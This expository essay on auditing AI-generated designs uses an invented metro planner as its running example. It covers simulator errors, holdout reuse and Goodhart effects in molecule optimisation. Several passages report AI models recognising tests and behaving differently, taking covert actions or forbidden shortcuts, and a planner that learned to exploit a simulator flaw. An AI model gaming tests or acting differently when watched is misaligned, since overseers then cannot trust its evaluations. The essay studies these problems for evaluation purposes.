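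An engineer could test an AI-generated transit plan by loading the network into a traffic simulator, adding a million simulated passengers, delaying one train by ten minutes and counting the missed connections. The count doesn't depend on how convincing the plan is. The test is less informative if the simulator is inaccurate or if the AI planner has already learned from its results.

In an invented example, a city wants an average journey of 35 minutes or less, and the auditor passes any plan that meets this target in the simulator. The true average would be 37 minutes under a slow plan and 33 under a fast one. The simulator reports the true average plus a random error that follows a bell curve.

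| Simulator | Slow plans that pass | Fast plans that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of 1 minute | 2% | 98% | 43 |
| Standard error of 2 minutes | 16% | 84% | 5.3 |
| Standard error of 5 minutes | 34% | 66% | 1.9 |
| Standard error of 2 minutes, after the planner trained on its results | 69% | 99% | 1.4 |

The simulator in the last row assumes that trains stop for 30 seconds at every station, however many people are trying to board. During training, the planner learned to lower the simulated journey time by sending most passengers through one enormous interchange, where real trains would stand for minutes. In this example, the simulator underestimates the journey time of every plan from this planner by three minutes. It is as accurate as before on other designers' plans, but when it passes one of this planner's plans, that is now weaker evidence than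 a pass from the much cruder simulator in the third row.

An auditor who knew about the three minutes could subtract them, but she could discover them only by comparing the simulator's results with real trains or with a second simulator that handles boarding differently.

Testing in a simulator also relies on human judgement about what to simulate. Even a perfectly accurate simulator will give an excellent score to a timetable with no slack unless someone thinks to include late trains.

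### Predicted results and executed results

A simulator's predictions are much quicker to check for robot movements than for metros, since nobody can build a hundred metros to test them. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, compared predicted with executed results for thousands of short movements to choose good examples for training a robot's control model.

Their main test used 384 starting situations with five candidate movements each. One movement came from a demonstration or saved records, and the control model generated the other four. Each movement had at most eight commands, sent at 20 per second, so it lasted no more than 0.4 seconds. A video model generated a clip predicting what each movement would do. A reward model then scored the clip, and the team compared its scores with what happened when they executed the same commands.

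The team scored the quality of each executed movement with a fixed formula that covers progress, correctness, handling, stability and safety. People chose the weights, but the score did not include anyone's approval of the clips. The experiment therefore measures only prediction error, without any training to impress a judge.

| Rule for replacing the existing movement | Replacements | Better when executed | Worse when executed | Average quality over all situations |
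|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace it | 0 | – | – | 0.444 |
| Take the highest predicted score | 310 | 91 | 219 | 0.460 |
| Also require a clear predicted lead | 186 | 65 | 121 | 0.459 |
| Also require a low estimated risk of overrating | 111 | 52 | 59 | 0.460 |

When the team trusted the highest prediction, 71% of the replacements turned out worse than the movement they replaced. Average quality still rose, because the successes gained more than the failures lost. So the predictions were useful for someone who needs hundreds of training examples and can live with many mistakes. A city builds one network, and for a single choice these odds are poor. ("Worse" here means worse than an existing movement, which may itself have been quite good, so it doesn't mean that 71% of the choices were bad.)

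A reward model picked the best of the five movements 30% of the time when given only the starting image, the instruction and the commands. The imagined clips raised this to 33%, and recordings of the actual executions raised it to 51%. By that measure, the imagined clips gave about 15% of the improvement that the recordings gave, for movements lasting less than half a second.

The low-risk rule in the last row of the table uses a second model. The team trained it on other movements, for which they had both predictions and executions, to recognise cases where the reward model's score was high, the real quality was low and the difference was large. Of the 310 replacements, 23 fit that description. They made up 23% of the fifth that the second model rated riskiest and 2% of the fifth it rated safest. An evaluator's errors can thus be partly predictable, but training the second model to predict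 them required thousands of executed movements.

Better selection also made the robot somewhat more successful. Across 40 tasks, its success rate was 73.3% when trained on the existing movements, 74.2% when trained on the movements with the highest predicted scores, and 76.3% with the full method. However, the full method did a percentage point worse than training on the existing movements in one of the four groups of tasks.

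In these results, "executed" means run in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The results therefore show how well a video model predicts a physics simulator, which has errors of its own. A separate part of the study used a real robot arm, but there the reward model scored recordings of real movements instead of imagined ones. The gap between imagined movements and those of a physical robot could be larger than the gap Kong and colleagues measured.

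### Systems that recognise a test

Even a perfect measurement in the sandbox shows only what the system did there. If the system can tell a test from real use (an ability researchers call evaluation awareness), it may behave differently in the two.

Its effect on a test depends on two things. Let r be the share of test cases in which the system takes itself to be in a test, and r′ the share of real cases in which it wrongly does so. Let a be its success rate when it believes that it is in a test and b its success rate otherwise. If test cases and real cases are equally hard, then

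success in the test − success in use = (r − r′)(a − b).

With invented values of 70% for r, 10% for r′, 95% for a and 80% for b, the system succeeds in 90.5% of test cases and 81.5% of real ones. If a and b are equal, the two success rates are the same however often the system recognises tests. An auditor therefore can't work out how much to discount a pass from the recognition rate alone.

The rates have nevertheless become high, rising from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025. In the same study, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests, but OpenAI cautioned that the results might be confounded. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding remarks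 about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have been specific to tests.

In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) reported much higher rates in a study of six models at OpenAI. The study compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, according to the Argentine news site Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

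All six models did worse in the test when they thought somebody was checking, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The reason seems to be what they thought the test was for, since a model that suspects a trick may well ignore a genuine warning. The models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

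These two percentages alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, since harder cases could produce both wrong guesses and failures. But Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which they told a model only that it was in an evaluation, and its performance didn't change significantly. It did substantially better when they named the correct objective and substantially worse when they named the wrong one. They matched test cases with real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

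In the transit sandbox, the data might include a quote for a tunnel at a tenth of the usual price. A planner may question the price if it takes the quote for a test of vigilance, or use the figure if it takes the quote for a test of obedience. The engineers could reach the wrong conclusion about the real city in either case, so a failed sandbox run can mislead them as much as a pass.

Anthropic measures how often internal signs that a model is treating a situation as a test are connected to a concrete choice, which is narrower than how often the model mentions a test. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that this connection was present. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts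 reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic's figure gives some information about r in the formula above but very little about a − b.

In May 2026, Anthropic described the second factor's effects on the behaviour of Opus 4.8 as apparently modest. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a large effect in a newer model. Adding one line saying that a task belonged to a benchmark reduced the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell from 57% to 53%. The new model's apparent lead over the old one therefore grows from 23 to 46 percentage points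 when the line is added. peralice describes this as a couple of days' tentative work, and the figures come from a single artificial task.

Other reports also describe an increase but don't give comparable numbers. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 said it recognized a test significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of such recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Part of the rise may come from ordinary training. In March 2026, OpenAI described joint work with Apollo Research in which reasoning about grading and oversight increased during training aimed at capabilities.

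High rates aren't universal, though. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) studied how models report the influence of hints about someone's preferences. On its tasks, 11 of 15 models showed recognition in under 5% of cases in every condition. So the rate depends a lot on the test as well as the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, try to measure both how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is.

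Counting a model's remarks about being tested may also miss cases where it recognizes a test without saying so in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to do this, so that researchers can check their measurements against a known case. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model believed the test was real use.

A realistic sandbox can also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even tests based on real conversations can contain small inconsistencies in simulated tool replies. An invented city can contain many similar errors, such as a river that flows uphill or a census that gives every district a round number of residents.

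If the system recognizes that a city is invented, its plan for that city is weaker evidence about its plan for the real one. Engineers can partly get around this problem with a planner, unlike with an agent that acts in the world by itself. They can have the system design the real city's network inside the sandbox and simulate that plan before anyone builds it. The simulator measures the plan under consideration, whatever the system believed while designing it.

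### Cities unlike any in training

The engineers' second test, on outlandish cities, checks whether the system still works under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs it was trained on and those it is given later. In the simplest case, called covariate shift, the mix of cities changes but the best network for any given city stays the same. A shift is harder to handle when it changes what counts as a good network for the same city, as when half the commuters start working from home.

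Testing a planner on a city with no centre can expose mistakes in its designs. Suppose the city has six equal districts at the corners of a regular hexagon, each 5 kilometres from its two neighbours and from the empty middle. Four trips in five go to a neighbouring district, and the rest are spread evenly over the other three. A planner that learned from cities with busy centres might draw three straight lines that cross in the middle. A single ring round the edge would be a better plan and would need the same 30 kilometres of track.

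With the crossing lines, every journey is 10 kilometres long, and 93% of passengers change trains in a place where nobody lives or works. On the ring, the average journey is 6.3 kilometres and nobody changes. The crossing lines could have been an excellent plan for a city with a busy centre, so tests on ordinary cities would not have revealed that the planner draws them whether or not they suit the city.

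Tests on typical inputs can easily miss such a habit because the cases that expose it are rare. Write F(x) for the share of the system's plans for cities of type x that are bad. The share of bad plans in the test is then

Σ P′(x) F(x).

Suppose 95% of the cities in an ordinary test set have a centre and 5% don't. If 2% of the plans for cities with a centre are bad, and 40% of the plans for cities without one are bad, then 3.9% of all plans are bad. An engineer who tests one plan for each of 20 cities picked at random from this mix has a 45% chance of seeing no bad plan. If she tests 20 cities without a centre instead, that chance is about 0.004%.

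That calculation assumes that she recognises a bad plan when she sees one, but she may not in the hexagonal city. Three lines crossing in the middle look like many successful metro maps. The system could truthfully add that no journey is longer than 10 kilometres, while the longest on the ring is 15. Suppose reviewers pass all the good plans and 90% of the bad ones for cities without a centre. They then reject only 4% of the plans, and the chance that 20 strange cities produce no rejection rises from 0.004% back to 44%.

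The test therefore exposes a system that visibly fails outside familiar cases, but not one whose designs are wrong and still look right. The system's knowledge of transit may not carry over to an unfamiliar city, while its knowledge of what reviewers like carries over well because the reviewers are the same people. Its plans would then get worse without looking worse, and the engineers would conclude that it is robust.

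Even if a perfect evaluator finds no bad plans for 20 cities drawn at random from some category, the share of bad plans in that category could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also gives no evidence about categories that nobody thought to include.

### Reviewers are outside familiar cases too

An input that is unusual for the system is often unusual for the people who judge its output. For example, a seaside resort might have 50,000 people in town for eleven months of the year and 400,000 in August, an average of about 79,000. A train network sized for that average would be comfortable most of the year but would have five times the intended crowd in August. A reviewer who normally works on commuter cities, where demand changes little from month to month, might check the average load and approve the design. Her usual method would then fail on a case that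 the engineers chose as a strict test.

A reviewer's estimates may become noisier on unfamiliar cases. In the table of simulators, raising the standard error from 2 minutes to 5 raised the false-positive rate from 16% to 34% and lowered the likelihood ratio from 5.3 to 1.9. The same loss of accuracy in a reviewer's estimates would have the same effect.

The false-positive rate doesn't have to rise, because people can respond to unfamiliar designs with caution. If the noisier reviewer lowers her cutoff for the estimated journey from 35 minutes to 32, her false-positive rate returns to 16%. A pass then regains some of its value as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7, but she passes only 42% of the fast plans. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and real reviewers could vary a great deal in how they judge unusual networks.

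Evaluators sometimes handle unfamiliar data better than this suggests. Kong and colleagues trained a reward model and a risk estimator on simulated movements, then applied them to recordings of a real robot arm, choosing one movement from each of 60 sets of five. Choosing by the reward model alone gave 35 clean completions, in which the robot finished the task without collisions or other unwanted contact. Adding the risk estimator and the required lead raised this to 42. The estimator apparently remained useful on images unlike those it had learned from, though 60 choices across three tasks are not many. Kong and colleagues leave open how much new execution data the estimator would need when the robot's control model or the candidate movements change.

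Even when the city is ordinary, an intensive search can produce designs unfamiliar to the evaluator, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Outlandish inputs also make it more likely that the planner will recognize the test, since a city of perfect hexagons, for example, is obviously not real. As the engineers move further from familiar cases, they may uncover more weaknesses in the planner, but the reviewers become less reliable and the test becomes more obvious.

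In July 2026, after incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI argued that tests are most useful when they reflect the situations and task lengths of real use. It built new tests from failures it had already observed, and found that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in use. A transit engineer could likewise start from places where real networks failed, such as resorts where transport came to a standstill in August. These cities are unusual but plausible, and people already know what went wrong there. They are a less complete test than invented cities because they include only failures that have already happened.

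### Instruments, known answers and fixed criteria

An auditor can learn more from both tests by relying less on impressions and more on measured outcomes, but the measuring instrument also needs checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic loop that rewrote the instructions of an AI judge of code quality. The loop kept whichever version brought the judge's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, closest to a set of reference ratings. One version replaced the scoring guide with a meaningless placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the software silently entered a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the reference average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the placeholder.

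The loop followed a numerical criterion set in advance, but the judge was broken, so this could happen without anyone fooling it. Testing the judge on one excellent program and one terrible program could have revealed the fault, since both got a 3. The transit engineers could check their simulator in the same way, by running it on an existing network's timetables from a good year and a bad year and comparing the results with the recorded delays.

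Inputs with known answers do the same for the planner. In the hexagonal city, anyone can work out the average journey by hand, so a plan that averages 10 kilometres is clearly worse than the ring, however well the system argues for it. Wahi also plants cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating or a fault. In a transit version, engineers might request a line that carries 60,000 passengers an hour, using trains and signals that can carry at most 40,000. The system should reply that this is impossible. If it instead produces a confident plan with supporting metrics, the engineers have good reason to doubt its other metrics.

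The known answers have to be right. In another of Wahi's cases, a corrupted label led the loop to delete correct rules for checking contracts, because deleting them improved its agreement with the label. Known answers also lose their value if they leak. Wahi describes agents that scored 100% after finding stored answers, though their true rate was 68%. Wahi therefore keeps a fixed set of cases out of the improvement process, though even these become less reliable if people keep basing decisions on them.

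Wahi's evidence comes from one author's experience with ten sets of 9 to 100 cases, without a controlled comparison. It is good evidence that these faults happen, but weaker evidence of how much the remedies help.

Deciding beforehand what counts as failure prevents a more ordinary error, which is choosing the measure that matters after seeing the results. Suppose a slow plan has a 16% chance of looking good on any one measure. With ten independent measures, it has about an 82% chance of looking good on at least one, and reviewers who choose afterward can pick that one. A system that supplies its own metrics and arguments makes this error easier to make, because it can draw attention to whichever measure came out well.

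Fixing the criterion also settles in advance whether a measurement or an opinion takes precedence when they disagree. In Wahi's set-up, a change needs approval from an AI reviewer and must also pass mechanical checks that the reviewer can't overrule. The system keeps the change only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall afterwards.

Before the first run, the transit engineers could write down that a plan fails if more than 5% of passengers miss a connection on a morning when one train in twenty runs ten minutes late. The timetable without slack would then fail, regardless of the arguments made for it.

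## What repeated auditing and repair does

An audit can lose its independence even when the system that produces the designs has learned nothing about people. Suppose reviewers reject a transit plan because two lines stop a street apart. The engineers change the planning system and submit its new plan for review, repeating this until a plan passes. They never trained the system on approval, but they kept the version whose plan the reviewers approved. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and expect it to favour designs that fool the reviewers.

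In the worst case, the planning system cannot produce a good network. The table shows the chance that one of its plans passes anyway, assuming the reviewers' mistakes on different plans are independent.

| Number of audits | Reviewers who pass 2% of bad plans | Reviewers who pass 20% of bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 49% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% |

Reviewers who pass 20% of bad plans will almost certainly approve at least one bad plan within twenty attempts. A city told only that a plan passed its audit should therefore ask how many plans failed first.

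### Twenty audits against 76,800 verdicts

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this pressure is weaker than optimising against human judgement directly, which happens much more often. Training runs by Lyu and colleagues support this argument. Each of their main runs, though small, had 300 steps with 256 answers per step, or 76,800 verdicts, which is 3,840 times as many as in a cycle of twenty audits. In those runs, a flawed pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before the system began to exploit it, so twenty audits would be far too few for that kind of trial and error.

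Training gets very little out of each verdict because it only makes some answers slightly more likely, whereas an engineer who reads that the reviewers disliked an empty area near the harbour can redraw the map that afternoon. In Wahi's production loops, an AI model read the failed cases and rewrote another system's instructions. Each loop ran for roughly five rounds on at most 100 cases, yet one still arrived at the vocabulary that its judge favoured. Gozel's search filled up with flawed programs that its judge rated highly after only 96 candidates per run.

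So the claim is convincing for blind trial and error, but less so when whoever makes the repairs understands the reviewers' reasons. In 2019 it was natural to imagine human engineers making them. If an AI system trained on human writing makes them instead, the outer loop of auditing and repair contains a model of humans even when the planner doesn't.

### How much twenty verdicts can reveal

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so twenty verdicts carry at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. With that much information, Russo and Zou's bound on selection bias allows an average overrating of up to σ√(2 × 13.9), or about 5.3σ, where σ is the scale of the reviewers' errors.

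Only an unusual audit cycle could reach that ceiling. The bound depends only on the information in the choice of the final design, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of designs the engineers might choose. If they pick from the twenty plans they submitted, the limit is log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, and the bound is 2.4σ. With normally distributed errors and equally good plans, the best-rated of twenty is overrated by about 1.9σ. To use all 20 bits, the engineers would need a different design for each of the million possible sequences of verdicts, and every sequence would have to be equally likely. A cycle that stops at the first pass has only 21 possible outcomes, because the pass comes in one of the twenty rounds or not at all.

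Engineers can produce a plan that is overrated by more than 1.9σ if they combine parts of different designs. Suppose a plan has twenty features, each with two equally good versions, such as two colour schemes for the map. Reviewers slightly overrate one version and underrate the other, by the same amount for every feature. If each verdict depends on just one feature, engineers can find the overrated version of every feature with twenty audits. A plan that combines them all is overrated by √20 σ, or about 4.5σ, where σ is the typical error on a plan with randomly chosen versions.

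These calculations assume that the engineers learn only whether a plan passed. If they also receive written comments, counting verdicts gives no useful limit, because a page of comments can carry thousands of bits.

### Keeping a test out of training

Developers can also hold a test back until training is over. Matt MacDermott's 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues that this is much better than training on the test, even if developers keep retrying until a system passes. The post is about alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended), but the argument also applies to transit plans.

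In MacDermott's example, the developers have a list of training ideas, and only 10% of them produce an aligned system. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The test is easy to get around, because a tiny change to a misaligned system that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

If the developers reward passing during training, MacDermott expects only about 10% of the systems that pass to be aligned, because training will probably find the tiny change. They could instead run the test at the end, throw away any system that fails and start again with another random idea. Out of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would then pass, along with 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a system that passes would have a 50% chance of being aligned. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10%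 figure is a guess about how training behaves.

He compares this to two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker, and who test candidates by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stops strangers in the street until one of them can do it, and that person does speak French. Bob puts up a poster describing the test and the prize, so the first passer-by looks up the translation. An audit cycle is like Alice's search if the engineers discard each rejected plan and start afresh, but becomes more like Bob's test if they pass the reviewers' objections to the planner.

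MacDermott accepts that most real validation is somewhere in between, since developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. He also accepts that a weak test helps little if the developers' ideas rarely produce aligned systems. If 1% of systems are aligned and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%.

One commenter objected that the training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general. That would make repeated audits less reliable. Suppose the engineers' approach is equally likely to work, in which case 60% of its plans are good, or to fail, in which case none are. The reviewers pass 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. A plan that passes first time then has a 66% chance of being good, but one that passes after four rejections has only a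 12% chance, because four rejections are strong evidence that the approach doesn't work. If the engineers always continue until a plan passes, they end up with a good one 44% of the time, compared with 66% if the attempts were unrelated.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, makes the same point about failures and adds the cost of discarded systems. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of systems pass, so developers need between five and six attempts on average. At the reply's illustrative price of $10 billion per training run, those attempts would cost about $56 billion.

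The reply's main objection is that training on a test can also make systems better. This training tends to make a pass weaker evidence of alignment, but it may raise the odds that a system is aligned before it is tested. If it raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60% and made the test uninformative, the developers would get an aligned system 60% of the time, which is better than 50%, and on the first attempt. The reply suggests this is most plausible early in training, when a system is too weak to fake its answers and its values are still forming. Another commenter added that no training run is a neutral starting point, because ordinary training objectives already overlap with most tests.

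These objections show that holding a test back isn't always the best way to get a good system. They don't help someone judging the finished system, because a test that every system passes can't distinguish good systems from bad ones. The reply agrees that developers who only want to measure alignment should keep the test out of training. When the test is good and developers have several attempts, it recommends finding and dropping bad training ideas rather than waiting for a system to pass by luck.

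### When developers reuse a test set

Statisticians study the same problem with holdout sets, cases that developers keep out of training and use to check the result. Suppose the engineers score 100 versions of their planner on the same 10,000 test cities. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the error in the scores for k versions and n cases. If the engineers choose the versions without looking at the test results, the error is on the order of √(log k / n), or about 2 percentage points here. If each version can depend on earlier results, the error can be as large as √(k / n), or about 10 points.

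Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how easily reusing a holdout set can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. They generated data in which each case had 10,000 measurements of random noise and a label set by a coin toss, so no method could predict the label with better than 50% accuracy. They kept measurements that seemed to correlate with the label in both the training set and a holdout set of 10,000 cases, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same holdout set.

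Ordinary reuse seems to do less harm than this. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a study of more than a hundred machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of the kind it studied in about 60% of automated searches for a model's settings. One reason may be that successive models are similar and make many of the same mistakes, which leaves less chance variation to exploit. Repaired versions of one transit planner would probably be similar too. Having many possible answers may also help. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the worst-case harm is smaller when each question has many possible answers, but an audit that ends in pass or fail has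 only two.

Reusing a test is riskier when it gives detailed feedback. Allouah and Duchi attacked four sets of language model tests by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models and using the results to build a final one. In 48.5% of trials where the attacker saw only new records for the overall score, the final model ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks. They leave open how often this happens in normal development. But reviewers of a transit plan usually comment on cost, coverage, comfort and much else, which is closer to the second kind of feedback.

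### Remedies that a human audit could use

A new test in every round prevents the engineers from fitting their repairs to a particular set of cases. Inventing new cities takes little effort, but finding new reviewers takes more, since twenty rounds with five new reviewers each would require 100 people. Using new reviewers also doesn't help with a blind spot that all 100 share.

Limiting the number of audits in advance is easier. To keep the chance of approving something from a hopeless system below 5%, reviewers who hold twenty audits can pass only about 0.25% of bad plans in each one. With three audits, they can pass about 1.7%. Both standards are hard for people to meet, but the second is conceivable. The limit works only if the engineers abandon the approach when they reach it, instead of asking for another round.

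The reviewers could also withhold their comments and report only pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the earlier results could have taken N different forms, the chance that the next check goes wrong is at most N times what it would be on a fresh test. In a cycle that stops at the first pass, N is always 1, because every earlier audit must have failed. The engineers could have planned all twenty repairs beforehand, so repairing the system after a rejection without comments adds no risk beyond the risk of another attempt. This assumes that the engineers knew nothing about the reviewers' quirks at the start and learn nothing from them along the way.

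Many developers keep improving a system after it passes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting argument to this case. Its method compares each new version with the current one on a fixed set of tasks and reveals only whether the new version replaces it. The evidence required for replacement increases with the number of possible histories. With one candidate per round, a 5% error limit for the whole process and half of that limit allocated to this comparison, the first new version must win eight out of eight tasks on which the two versions' results differ, or a similarly lopsided share of a larger number. In round 20, after three replacements, the minimum rises to 29 out of 29.

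In a test of the method, a language model proposed changes over 200 rounds to programs that predict the type of forest on a piece of land. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other methods were not real improvements, compared with none under this method, and its final programs were almost as good as the best of the others. But each evaluation set had 2,000 or 10,000 cases with known answers, which a transit audit will never have.

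Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, lets developers see more than pass or fail. It would work on transit plans as follows:

1. The engineers choose a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of passengers who make their connections in a city.
2. A program computes the average score on practice cities, which the engineers can study freely, and on hidden cities, which they can't see.
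3. It compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the practice average, so the engineers learn only that the hidden cities roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, the program returns the hidden average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

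The noise ensures that no single hidden city has much effect on the answers, so the engineers can't fit their planner to it. With high probability, every answer given within the budget is close to the true average for all cities of that kind. This guarantee holds only if the hidden cities are independent random draws from the cities that matter and the engineers have no other access to them. The engineers can then ask an enormous number of questions, as long as few of them reveal a large difference.

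The proof's formula requires a holdout set of about 23 million hidden cases to answer twenty questions to within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, if all twenty might reveal a difference. A tighter analysis in *The Everlasting Database* (2018) reduces this to about 11 million. Dwork and colleagues say their constants are not meant for direct use, and 10,000 hidden cases were enough to prevent overfitting in their noise experiment. But no team of reviewers could judge 10,000 transit plans. A simulator could generate that many mornings of traffic, though it could generate fresh mornings just as easily, so the engineers would hardly need a reusable set.

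The guarantee also covers only the choice of cases, not whether the score measures the right thing.

Human auditors can still separate practice cases from hidden ones. One group of reviewers could discuss every plan with the engineers, while a second group sees only the plans the first has approved and answers pass or fail. Wahi similarly keeps some test cases out of the repair process and reports only the pass rate on them. On the largest set, one round of improvements raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. The smaller sets had only four to eight hidden cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points. A second group of human reviewers would usually have about as few plans to judge.

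### Auditors can overfit too

The same thing can happen when developers repair the auditor. Wahi tuned an AI judge of code quality on 15 directories of code until it gave exactly the same score as senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, it matched the reference scores 51.9% of the time. If it again matched on 12 of the original 15, it matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

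Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is probably part of the explanation. But people had scored only 15 of the 54 directories. Another model, adjusted to agree with those people, had scored the other 39, so some of the disagreement may come from that model's mistakes. Fifteen cases are also so few that, even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be consistent with a true rate between about 52% and 96%.

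Wahi also tried to improve the judge over six rounds on the full set. Four rounds of changes to its scoring guide and reasoning steps never raised agreement above the original 46.3%. The last round made the judge write its reasons before giving a score, and agreement reached 51.9%. Wahi treats this as a real improvement, and it may be one, but the gain is three directories (28 matches instead of 25), and it is the best of six results on the same 54 directories.

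A team of human reviewers could overfit by adding a question to its checklist after every flaw it missed. The checklist would cover more of the team's past mistakes but might not help it catch the next flaw. To test for this, the team could set aside some old projects whose outcomes it knows, revise the checklist without discussing them, and see whether the new version separates the good projects from the bad ones better than the old version did.

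## Designs that were built and measured

Drug researchers, protein engineers and chip designers can often check a design's computed score against a laboratory experiment, or against software that wasn't used to produce the design. These comparisons are evidence about what happens when a search optimizes heavily for an imperfect score. They are not evidence about persuasion, because nobody in these fields is trying to please a reviewer.

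Some scores are easy to exploit. A common exercise for molecule-generating systems is to maximise a score based on logP, a measure of how a substance divides between water and an oily alcohol. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) points out that a very long carbon chain gets a very high score, although such chains are unlikely in the training data. Docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein, can be exploited too. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) reports that optimising the docking score alone produced greasy molecules of a kind that sticks to many proteins and dissolves badly. This was a single run to illustrate the problem, and the paper calls the results "not meaningful molecules".

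A chemist can see at a glance what is wrong with these molecules, but errors in a score learned from data are harder to spot.

### Three scores for one molecule

Renz and colleagues devised a test for such errors in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019). They used classifiers that predict whether a molecule will act on a particular protein. Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and its score was the share of trees that voted "active". For each protein, the team split the known molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers:

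- The optimisation score came from a classifier trained on the first half, and the search tried to raise this score.
- The model control score came from a classifier trained on the same half with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.
- The data control score came from a classifier trained on the second half.

If a molecule's first score is 0.9 and its second is 0.4, the high score probably comes from a quirk of one particular random forest. If the first two scores agree and the third is low, the quirk probably comes from the first half of the data.

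Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times each on three proteins. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes on the paper, the optimisation score rose faster than both control scores for every combination of method and protein. The data control score sometimes stopped rising or fell while the optimisation score was still increasing, and it ended further below the optimisation score than the model control score did. Many high-scoring molecules also contained groups of atoms that chemists would reject as too reactive or impossible to make. The team recommended stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

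Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, tested whether the three scores agreed before any search began. They set aside a tenth of the known molecules, trained the classifiers on the rest, and compared the scores on the set-aside molecules and close variants of them. Among the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the data control score already differed from the optimisation score by about 0.3. For the protein EGFR, the best of these molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2.

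Langevin and colleagues then worked out how low the control scores should fall if the search had exploited nothing new. For each generated molecule, they looked up the control scores of ordinary molecules with a similar optimisation score, and from those scores calculated a range that should contain 95% of cases. The control scores in the search never fell below that range, so they blame the predictors and the data more than the search. The EGFR data contained only 842 molecules, 40 of them active, so each classifier learned from about 18 active molecules.

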